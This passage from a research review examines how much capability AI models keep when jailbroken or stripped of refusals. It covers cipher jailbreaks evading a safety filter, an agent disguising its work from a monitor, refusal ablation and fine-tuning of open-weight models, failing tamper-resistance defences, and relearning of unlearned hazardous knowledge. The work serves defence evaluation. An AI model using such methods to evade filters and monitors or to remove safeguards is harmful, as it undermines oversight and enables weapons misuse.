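| Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 2 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 6 | 8 |

The mean loss in accuracy falls from 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Guessing makes the weaker models' losses look smaller than they are. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from chance raises the loss on WMDP from 33% to 47% for Haiku 4.5, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

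At maximum effort, Opus 4.6 still loses 7.7% on average, and nearly two-thirds of that loss comes from one test, CloningScenarios. Without that test, the mean loss would be about 3.5%. The models' baseline scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests it has only 33 questions, so each would be worth three percentage points.

The CloningScenarios results also show that the loss and the threat can rise together. Maximum effort raised Opus 4.6's baseline score from 75.8% to 97.0% and its average jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%. The percentage loss went up because the baseline rose faster, but the attacker got more right answers.

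Much of the improvement comes from the ability to read disguised text. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy closely tracked success in decoding. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced capability much less for Sonnet 4 than for Haiku 4.5, and the loss stayed below 10% from Sonnet 4 onward.

Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce the model's capability more. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) that a jailbreak added to the question had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss of capability, and the relationship held with and without ciphers. After accounting for length, the researchers found no measurable effect from how unusual the text was.

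### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each test requires by comparing a non-jailbroken model's best score with its score when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP, 7 on ProtocolQA and on VCT, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. On average across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

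Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model has more chances to make a mistake when it must decode a request, follow odd instructions and solve a problem at the same time, and that one early mistake can spoil every later step. They didn't test this explanation, and they caution that five tests are too few to establish the pattern, particularly as the tests differ in subject and length. The pattern is weaker at maximum effort, where Opus 4.6 lost about as much on GPQA Diamond as on VCT. Extra reasoning seems to recover much of the lost capability, except on CloningScenarios, where the jailbreaks typically added nearly 16,000 tokens to each question.

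Many harmful requests resemble the reasoning tests more than the recall tests. Wu and colleagues sampled 807 answers from five jailbreak collections, and 39.9% of them set out steps in sequence. A small drop in scores on biosecurity facts is therefore weak evidence that a jailbroken model can still produce a working procedure.

The losses were larger when the model had to work as an agent, using tools and delegating parts of the job to copies of itself. Zhu and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained to answer all requests. The model's average score was 58.6% without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks reduced it by 40.0% on average, compared with 8 to 15% for the same model on the question-and-answer tests. Individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

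Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They wanted the agent to disguise its work throughout, because a monitor would otherwise notice what it was doing, but with the cipher jailbreaks it did so in only 27.5 to 76.5% of its turns. An attacker who had to maintain the disguise in every turn might lose more capability, though a more skilful one might lose less. The 40% is an estimate for one rather awkward way of adapting the jailbreaks, and it is little evidence of the least that an agent could lose.

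In earlier tests, agents lost much less capability under a jailbreak. *AgentHarm* (2024) compared jailbroken agents' scores on harmful tasks with the same agents' scores on harmless tasks, leaving out refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82% on the harmless ones, and GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. These agents were following one simple jailbreak template and didn't have to work in cipher. Nikolić and colleagues note that some of the scoring also relied on a language model's judgment, such as whether a phishing email was convincing. The contrast with the 40% loss suggests that how much capability an agent loses depends heavily on what the attacker must do to avoid detection.

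### Evasion and loss on the same plot

Zhu and colleagues plotted each jailbreak's evasion of Anthropic's filter against its capability loss. The strongest attack, which was automated, had 92–100% evasion and a capability loss of under 5%.

A jailbreak built on planted instructions reached 84% on two of the three protected models and reduced capability by 10 to 14%. Some complex ciphers evaded the filter in 52 to 92% of cases but reduced the model's capability by about a third.

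Multiplying an attack's evasion rate by the fraction of capability it retains roughly estimates how much capability gets past the filter. The result is at least 87% for the strongest attack, 72 to 76% for the planted instructions and about 35 to 62% for the ciphers. The calculation assumes that evasion and capability loss are independent, but they may not be, because the filter checks the model's answer along with the request and is more likely to pass an answer too garbled to be dangerous. Some of the ciphers' evasion may therefore come from useless answers, in which case the estimate overstates what the attacker gets.

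Zhu and colleagues compared 135 variants of the strongest attack on Sonnet 4.5, using GPQA Diamond, to see whether variants that were better at evading the filter also reduced the model's capability more. The variants that did best against the filter reduced capability no more than the others (the correlation was −0.07). This is one reason the researchers advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability in a safety case.

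### Why larger models helped in only one study

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less capability when jailbroken, while Zhu and colleagues found that the loss fell steeply as models improved. Both findings may hold, because the studies cover different ranges of capability. The strongest Llama model that Nikolić and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 82.8% on WMDP without a jailbreak. The weakest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, Haiku 4.5, scored 82.2%, and it also lost a lot of capability when jailbroken. A single test of biology facts is a crude way to match models, and Haiku 4.5 may well be better at reasoning. Still, the loss could stay high up to roughly that level and fall beyond it.

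The two studies also tested different attacks. In the earlier study, the attacks that reduced capability most used another AI model to rewrite the request. Zhu and colleagues tested no attacks of this kind, since all 28 of theirs use fixed templates. A more capable model is better at reading a cipher, but it can't restore a detail that a rewrite has removed from the question. Rewriting attacks might therefore still reduce capability in models that handle ciphers easily.

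A mild attack can leave a model's capability intact, even on an older model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that a jailbreak prompt slightly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. Nikolić and colleagues also found attacks that caused little capability loss on every size of Llama. Together, these results suggest that the choice of attack can matter more than the choice of model.

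Effort probably also explains part of the difference. Raising Opus 4.6 to maximum effort cut its mean loss from about 11% to 8%. Under attack, Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it had to answer immediately, whereas Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort most often did best with a method that split the work into steps. An evaluator who prompted every model in the same simple way would underestimate the stronger ones and find a smaller difference between strong and weak models.

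The low losses on strong models can't be due to how the two studies count unanswered questions, because Zhu and colleagues' method can only make a loss look larger. That method might exaggerate how much the loss falls from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 if Haiku 4.5 more often failed to give an answer the researchers could mark.

The subject of the questions is a less likely explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from model size in either biology or mathematics. Running the rewriting attacks on models as strong as Opus 4.6, with several ways of asking each question, would distinguish between the remaining explanations, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

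### Newer models

There also seems to be no published measurement of the tax on models released after Opus 4.6. All the evidence that the tax shrinks as models become more capable comes from one company's tests of its own models. Zhu and colleagues expect other model families to follow the same trend but didn't test any.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured bypass rates on four newer models in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of 500 jailbreaks that experts helped assemble, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

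Timm and colleagues also estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures cover the expense of getting past the safeguards, not the accuracy the model loses afterwards. With hundreds of working jailbreaks to choose from, an attacker could pick whichever did the least damage to the model's answers.

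## Open-weight models after their refusal training is removed

An attacker who removes a model's refusals by changing its weights doesn't need a jailbreak for each request. Any resulting loss of ability also affects the model's answers to harmless questions, so evaluators can measure it with ordinary benchmarks. They still have to combine that measurement with how often the altered model complies with harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two figures. Hossain and colleagues instead set a capability floor, counting an attack's bypass rate only if the model retains a minimum level of capability.

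### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues built the Safety Gap Toolkit so that developers could see what an open-weight model will do once someone has removed its refusals. They measure knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and hacking whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They measure compliance with 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, using the StrongREJECT grader to decide whether the model complied. Their joint score is

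effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this product after the refusals have gone, minus the product before.

The toolkit includes two main ways of removing refusals. One is fine-tuning, either on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or on harmless data. The other is refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly without further training. The table gives the biology results for Llama 3 models, with the products calculated from the published accuracies and compliance rates. "Fine-tuning" here means the version with 51 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged answer quality separately, using each model's written answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

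| Parameters | Product, original | Product, ablation | Product, fine-tuning | Quality, original | Quality, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 80% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 89% | 74% |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 93% | 70% |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 97% | 84% |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | not tested | 0.68 | 97% | 92% |

After removal, the product of accuracy and compliance rises with every step up in model size. Between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, only about half of that growth comes from greater knowledge, and the rest comes from ablation working better on the larger model. After ablation, the larger model's accuracy was 46% higher (82% compared with 56%) and its compliance was 48% higher (99% compared with 67%).

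The safety gap widens overall as models grow, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but the gap after ablation is smaller at 70 billion parameters (0.66) than at 8 billion (0.73), because the original 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the biology requests. A developer could therefore narrow the gap by releasing a model that refuses less. In an extreme case, the smallest Qwen2.5 model has a negative gap of about −0.15, because the harmful fine-tuning lowered both its accuracy and its compliance with the biology requests, which fell from 74% to 51%. Since the gap measures how much the refusals were holding back, a reader needs the product of compliance and accuracy after removal to judge how dangerous the altered model is.

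Fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove refusals. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, raised its compliance with the biology requests from 0% to 86%. Training on the 51 harmful examples raised compliance to 73% and damaged answer quality more.

### Where the product goes wrong

Multiplying the two averages gives the share of requests that a model accepts and answers correctly only if acceptance and knowledge are independent, meaning the model is as likely to accept a request it can answer as one it can't. Suppose a model can answer half the requests and accepts half. The product is 0.25, but the true share could be anywhere from 0, if it accepts only requests it can't answer, to 0.5, if it accepts only those it can.

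With accuracy *a* and compliance *c* on the same set of requests, the true share lies between *a* + *c* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *c*. This range is narrow when either figure is close to 0 or 1. The ablated 8-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 74% and a compliance rate of 98%, so the true share must be between 0.72 and 0.74, however the two are related. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model had 57% and 58%, which allows anything from 0.15 to 0.57. The assumption therefore matters most for partial removals, where an evaluator might most want to know whether a safeguard still does some good.

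Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because the toolkit doesn't measure accuracy and compliance on the same requests. A model may correctly answer WMDP's questions about harmless facts but be unable to turn those facts into a working answer to a dangerous question. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product of accuracy and compliance would then be too high. It would be too low if the requests the model still refuses are mostly ones it would have answered wrongly.

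Nikolić and colleagues avoided the independence problem in their calculation for jailbreaks by measuring accuracy on the questions that the attacked model had answered. Doing the same here would require a set of dangerous requests with known correct answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such set and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

Guessing also inflates the product. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing and complies with every request would score about 0.25, well above the original 70-billion-parameter model's 0.15. Counting only accuracy above chance also widens the gap between sizes, with the ablated 70-billion model scoring 2.7 times as much as the 1-billion model, up from 2.2 times without the correction.

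The product also does not reflect the damage to written answers. Harmful fine-tuning changed the Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions by at most one point. But Dombrowski and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically cut answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was 5 to 8 points at 405 billion parameters. Ablation left answer quality within two points of the original at every size tested.

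The way the toolkit measures accuracy probably explains much of this contrast. It takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most likely as the first token. This lets an evaluator measure the knowledge of a model that would otherwise refuse, but the model never has to write a sentence. A fine-tuned model that has become poor at explaining anything would score just as well if it could still pick the right letter. Adding answer quality as a third factor would catch some of this decline, but would require another independence assumption.

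### Setting a floor instead

Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench around an attacker who wants a compliant model but won't accept a badly damaged one. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one alters the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

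They ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, varying the training settings. The ninth attack was too expensive for this, so they used one fixed configuration. They scored every resulting model for harmfulness with StrongREJECT and for general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They discarded any trial that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, and reported the highest harmfulness score among the rest. A model's worst case is its highest harmfulness score across all the attacks.

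All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defences scored from 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller set of trials, two larger models had similar scores of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Hossain and colleagues got the version of Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier, whose MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, when they removed the floor and chose the most harmful-looking result. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. StrongREJECT, which doesn't check whether answers are right, rated this nearly ruined model as more harmful than versions that had kept their abilities.

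A floor set as a share of each model's own ability doesn't make weak and strong models comparable. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often after tampering (12% and 10% of the time), and the smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were worse, not because it resisted tampering better.

### How high the floor should be

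The 10% limit is arbitrary as far as misuse is concerned. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so the choice of limit affects how models compare. Their appendix gives results for limits of 10% and 20% and for no limit, which is more informative than using one limit because readers can see how much harmfulness the attacker gains by accepting more damage to the model.

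A fixed limit also means that an attack counts in full if it removes 9.9% of a model's accuracy, but not at all if it removes 10.1%. If an attack lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 50%, the limit would exclude it for removing 15% of the model's accuracy. But an attacker choosing between models would care about the remaining 50%, which is still higher than the 45% or so that an untouched Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets.

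With only 560 questions, chance can determine whether an attack stays within the permitted loss. That loss is about 33 questions for a model that starts at 59%, but only about 10 for one that starts at 18%. Ten questions is 1.8 percentage points, and the standard error of a single score at that level is about 1.6 points. Asking the same questions before and after an attack reduces the error in the comparison but doesn't remove it.

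The search procedure introduces two further errors, in opposite directions. Taking the highest of up to 40 noisy scores tends to overstate harmfulness. But Hossain and colleagues searched for harmfulness alone and applied the floor on ability only afterwards, so some trials went to settings that wrecked the model. An attacker who searched for harmfulness and ability together might find a more harmful working model than TamperBench reports.

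### Which abilities to test

Requiring a minimum score on one test protects against a collapse in the model's abilities only if its other abilities hold up when that score does. Hossain and colleagues examined this with 48 combinations of model and attack, and the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10% in 28 of them. Scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of those 28 combinations.

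These figures support the claim that an attack that fails the floor has usually done broad damage. But using the floor assumes that an attack that passes has done little damage elsewhere. The figures don't test that assumption, because they leave out the 20 combinations in which MMLU-Pro fell by less than 10% or not at all. Across all 48 combinations, the changes in several other tests had rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.69 with the change in MMLU-Pro. The changes are related, but loosely enough that an attack could pass the floor and still damage something the attacker needs.

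WMDP, which supplies the knowledge factor in the Safety Gap Toolkit's product, was one of the weaker stand-ins. WMDP scores moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by less, and scores on a test of biology research skills did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. The knowledge factor may therefore stay nearly constant while the attack damages abilities a person would need to carry out a biological procedure.

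The software that people use in practice to strip refusals runs a check that takes even less computation. It measures how far an edit shifts the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer, assuming that a small shift means little damage. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, put the same cap on this shift for every edited model and found that the cap did not limit the loss of capability. An evaluator who accepts the software's figure as evidence of retained capability could therefore miss a substantial loss.

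Some changes may not appear on ability tests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares two models with their refusal-ablated versions on a decision-making task. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, yet one became less confident after ablation and the other more confident. Worse instruction-following did not explain the differences. None of the versions showed any skill at the task, so the result doesn't establish whether an attacker would gain or lose. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ablation hardly affects a model's answers, but they used 100 trivia questions, which would not detect a change of this kind.

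### The defended model or the undefended one

The choice of baseline can matter more than how high the floor is set. The TAR defence trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its refusals survive real ones. Tamirisa et al. (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning while preserving harmless capabilities. Hossain and colleagues tested the weights TAR's developers released and found the MMLU-Pro score of about 18% described earlier, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR.

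TamperBench allows an attack to reduce capability by up to 10%, measured from the defended model's score. An attack on TAR therefore passes if the model still scores at least about 16%. That model could have lost more than 60% of the undefended model's score, and the benchmark would still count the attack as having preserved capability. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by a modest 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it reduced usefulness for everyone by much more.

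Using the undefended model as the baseline creates the opposite problem. The floor would be about 40%, so an attack on TAR would have to more than double the accuracy of the model it started from to pass. Almost every attack would fail, and TAR would appear to resist tampering nearly perfectly, as would any defence that ruined the model before release.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) published enough figures in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* to try both baselines. They trained their own versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TAR and with another defence, SEAM, and then applied refusal ablation. They measured general ability with MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They scored each Alpaca answer by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer.

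| Added defence | MMLU before attack | MMLU after | Alpaca before attack | Alpaca after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 67.0 | 31.6 | 34.5 |
| SEAM | 63.0 | 61.5 | 31.3 | 35.1 |
| TAR | 47.4 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 21.6 |

The attack on TAR raised the model's MMLU score by a point relative to the defended model, but left it 29% below the undefended model. On Alpaca, the loss was 25% relative to the defended model and 32% relative to the undefended one. The attack would therefore pass a 10% floor in only one of the four combinations of test and baseline, MMLU measured from the defended model, which is the combination closest to TamperBench's rule.

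Publishing all three scores (undefended, defended and attacked) avoids having to choose, although outside evaluators may not have the undefended version. In these experiments the undefended version was a public model, so a real attacker would have used it instead of attacking the defended one.

Both measurements should also come from the same attack. Kuo and colleagues counted a harmful request as answered if any of 96 differently edited versions of the model answered it. By this measure, ablation raised the bypass rate on one set of requests from 5% to 26% for TAR and from 2% to 73% for SEAM. The ability scores in the table, however, come from a single edit chosen in advance. When the attacker could use only the edit that did best on a validation set, the bypass rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. The study doesn't report the ability of the other 95 versions, so TAR's MMLU score of 48.4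 probably belongs with a bypass rate of about 6% rather than 26%.

### Why claims of tamper resistance didn't hold up

Developers of a defence generally test it against attacks that resemble the ones they trained it on. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, and warned that such evaluations can easily make a safeguard seem more durable than it is. Small changes, such as a different random seed, implementation of the training program, prompt format or set of fine-tuning data, were enough to overturn the original conclusions. Attackers routinely make changes like these as they try different approaches.

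Hossain and colleagues show that a defence can look successful against a weak attack and still fail against a stronger one. They applied seven defences to each of three models and found that none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. They then tuned two of the defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Against this attack, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version of the attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every configuration of both defences.

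The simplest way to strengthen an attack is to keep training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates, for three passes through the data. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

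Some of these defences allow harmful training to remove a model's refusals but are designed to make its general ability collapse in the process, so that the attacker gets a compliant but useless model. An evaluator who measured only the bypass rate would record such a defence as a failure even if it worked as intended. CTRAP is a defence of this type. When the Zephyr model was attacked, its harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 and its general ability fell from 0.57 to 0.50. That loss of about 13% would exclude the final model under TamperBench's floor, but it is far from a collapse. An earlier point in the same run might have given the attacker a better trade-off between compliance and ability.

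A model's ability can also rise during an attack. Llama-2 with the Vaccine defence went from 0.45 to 0.54 on the ability tests as its harmfulness rose from 0.01 to 0.39. The fine-tuning apparently undid some of the damage the defence had done to the model's ability.

One defence, VAA, held in one setting, keeping Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 at every point measured. But the defended model's ability was only 0.43 before the attack, about a third lower than the undefended Zephyr's 0.66. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and can't say whether VAA would survive longer training. On Qwen3-8B, the same defence let harmfulness rise to 0.36 before it fell to 0.24, while ability dropped from 0.46 to 0.26.

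Measuring resistance in training steps makes a safeguard sound harder to remove than it is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Time and money describe the attack budget better, especially for readers who don't know how long a step takes.

Attackers may also skip training. SEAM belongs to the same group as CTRAP and is meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model. Refusal ablation involves no fine-tuning and doesn't seem to trigger this effect. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, a single edit chosen in advance raised SEAM's bypass rate to 58%, and an edit of this kind lowered the model's MMLU score by only 1.5 points. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more broadly that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance, because people who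 run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

### Newer defences and newer models

Researchers have responded by training against stronger simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a long attack during training and reuses the result many times to save computation. After one harmful fine-tuning attack, a model trained with PATCHER complied with 18% of the requests in a standard set, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. Most of this benefit disappeared when the attacker used a different harmful dataset, with figures of 71% and 76%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training under all nine combinations of attack data and test requests, with bypass rates from 72 to 97%. No independent team appears to have retested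 PATCHER.

Newer models might also resist tampering better without any special defence if developers have improved their refusal training. Young tested this in November 2026 with five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, using 972 harmful requests. After standard methods of refusal ablation, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below its predecessor's to 37 points above it. With a newer method that optimises the edit directly, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above.

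Some of these differences depended on the choice of requests. Under the standard methods, the newer Gemma model's refusals seemed harder to remove only because of a set of requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, they were easier to remove. Young also limited every edit to 100 search trials, so an attacker who runs a thousand might remove refusals that survived these tests.

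## Unlearned knowledge: telling resistance from general collapse

An attacker who removes a model's refusals can use any knowledge the model contains. Developers use unlearning to suppress the dangerous knowledge and leave the rest intact. The usual attack on unlearning is relearning, further training that brings the suppressed knowledge back.

Unlearned knowledge returns by degrees, so evaluators report how much of it came back instead of counting successes and failures. They need to measure at least accuracy on the target subject and general ability, both before and after the attack. Without the general ability scores, they can mistake a model that unlearning has ruined for one that resists relearning.

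### Measuring what comes back

Suppose a model originally answers a share *b* of the target questions correctly, a share *u* after unlearning and a share *r* after relearning. The absolute gain is

gain = r − u

To express the result as a fraction of the original ability, an evaluator first subtracts *c*, the score that guessing would earn:

share of original ability = (r − c) / (b − c)

Putting *u* in place of *r* gives the share that the model kept before the attack.

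In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text, to Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP fell from 69.8% to 32.9%. Brief training on 50 documents about the target subjects then raised it to 69.4%.

Guessing would score 25% on WMDP's four-option questions, so the model had (32.9 − 25) / (69.8 − 25), or 18%, of its original ability before the attack and 99% afterwards. Relearning therefore restored 81% of the original ability. Dividing 32.9 by 69.8 without correcting for guessing would give 47%, which overstates how much biology knowledge the model had kept, because guessing alone would produce most of the 32.9% score.

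The guessing score isn't always obvious. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) measured it for a test on film directors by asking about films that don't exist. A model can't know anything about these films, so its score on them comes from guesswork and habit.

Relearning can also teach a model facts it never had. If the attacker trains on the facts the evaluator tests, a high score may show new learning instead of recovery. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, avoid this by unlearning a set of facts, relearning 80% of them and testing on the other 20%. They choose the two parts to share as little information as possible, so that a higher score on the 20% points to knowledge that was still in the model.

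### Low recovery has several causes

The table shows biology results for six of the methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested on Llama-3.1-8B. The model originally scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on a general knowledge test. Both tests have four options per question. The fifth column uses the formula above and counts scores just below chance as zero.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Gain (points) | Share of original ability, relearned | General, unlearned | General, relearned |
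|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 0.7 | 102% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 5.7 | 100% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 36.5 | 99% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 41.8 | 98% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 1.4 | 0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0.0 | 0% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to assign lower probability to hazardous text. It ranks best by gain, but in this case it also destroyed nearly all the model's other knowledge. The model scored close to guessing on general knowledge, so it was useless to an attacker and to everyone else. ATU also has a tiny gain, but only because it removed nothing. An attacker ends up with about the same biology ability from the ATU, DPO, RMU and Adaptive-RMU models, although their gains range from 0.7 to 41.8 points.

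The average gain across biology and hacking questions was 27.4 points for RMU, 30.2 for Adaptive-RMU and between 0 and 1.2 for the collapsed models. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked 11 methods on this model, and none combined substantial forgetting, intact general ability and low recovery.

The same method can get a low figure for a different reason on another model. RMU's gain on Qwen3-32B was only 0.1 points because the settings that worked on Llama had no effect there. Qwen3-32B scored 81.5% on the biology questions before RMU and 83.0% after it, so the small gain is not evidence that unlearning lasts better on a larger model.

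As with TAR, TamperBench's capability floor would miss the damage to the collapsed models, so evaluators need the original model's general score too.

### What TRIAGE adds

Ataee and Triantafillou also calculate how strongly the model's prediction error on a set of texts responds to a small change in each weight they examine. They then measure how much this pattern of sensitivities changed during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. They do this for texts on the hazardous subject, neighbouring texts that the model should still handle, and general text from Wikipedia.

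If the pattern moves by less than 1.5% on all three sets of text, TRIAGE classes the unlearning as having done nothing. If the pattern moves by more than 1% on general text, and by at least three-quarters of its larger movement on the other two sets, TRIAGE classes the model as globally damaged. Ataee and Triantafillou chose the three-quarters threshold after seeing that no ratios in their results fell between 0.66 and 0.85. RMU moved the pattern by 7.1% on the hazardous texts and 0.2% on general text, while gradient ascent moved it by 4.2% on the hazardous texts and 15.3% on general text.

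Across the 11 attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the shift on hazardous texts had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gain from relearning. Without the three collapsed models, the rank correlation was 0.68 and the ordinary correlation was 0.76. Methods that changed the model more therefore tended to lose more of their effect under attack.

Much of this comes from the three methods that had no effect, because a model that has lost no knowledge can't regain any. For the five methods that changed the model without wrecking it, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.3. Five results are too few to show a negative relationship, but they give no reason to think the size of the shift predicts which working methods will last longer.

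Ataee and Triantafillou's comparison confirms that an ordinary general knowledge test would also have identified the collapsed models. A broad test is more likely to miss damage in neighbouring subjects. RMU lowered the model's general accuracy by only one point, but the unlearned model answered 58 of 100 computer security questions correctly, compared with 82 for the practically unchanged ATU model. After Adaptive-RMU, the model answered 32 correctly. A developer who wants to remove hacking knowledge but keep ordinary security knowledge also needs the computer security score.

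### Collapse that relearning undoes

Collapse doesn't always protect the target knowledge. On another model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent reduced general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%, and TRIAGE classed the result as globally damaged. Relearning still brought back 16.5 points of accuracy on the hazardous subjects.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, treat damage and permanence as separate questions. They call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses knowledge it should have kept, and reversible if relearning brings performance on the target close to its original level. This allows four combinations:

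| | Relearning restores the target | Relearning doesn't restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Other abilities intact | Suppressed knowledge | The aim of unlearning |
| Other abilities lost | Temporary collapse | Permanent collapse |

Xu and colleagues found that a single unlearning request usually suppressed knowledge in the model Yi-6B. The model's accuracy on the material to be forgotten was 78.9% before unlearning, and with several unlearning methods, one pass of relearning restored it to about 77%. Long series of requests, up to 100 in some tests, could make the model collapse. Relearning reversed the collapse at moderate settings but not at harsher ones.

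Temporary collapse is easy to mistake for permanent loss because weaker attacks don't reverse it. Xu and colleagues found that relearning restored a model in this state, but hostile prompts, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision did not. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that both the target knowledge and the general ability were permanently lost.

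This is why general ability needs measuring after the attack as well as before. A collapsed model that regains both the target subject and general ability works again, but one that regains little beyond the target subject may be of limited use to an attacker.

Xu and colleagues also found one case of forgetting that spared other abilities and seemed irreversible. However, they tested relearning with no more data than the original unlearning request contained, so a larger attack might have succeeded.

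### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Gains are hard to compare when one method has made the model forget more than another. Xiao and colleagues had this problem when they tested minor component unlearning (MCU), their addition to existing methods. MCU steers unlearning away from the strongest shared patterns in a model's internal activity. They found that relearning restores these patterns first.

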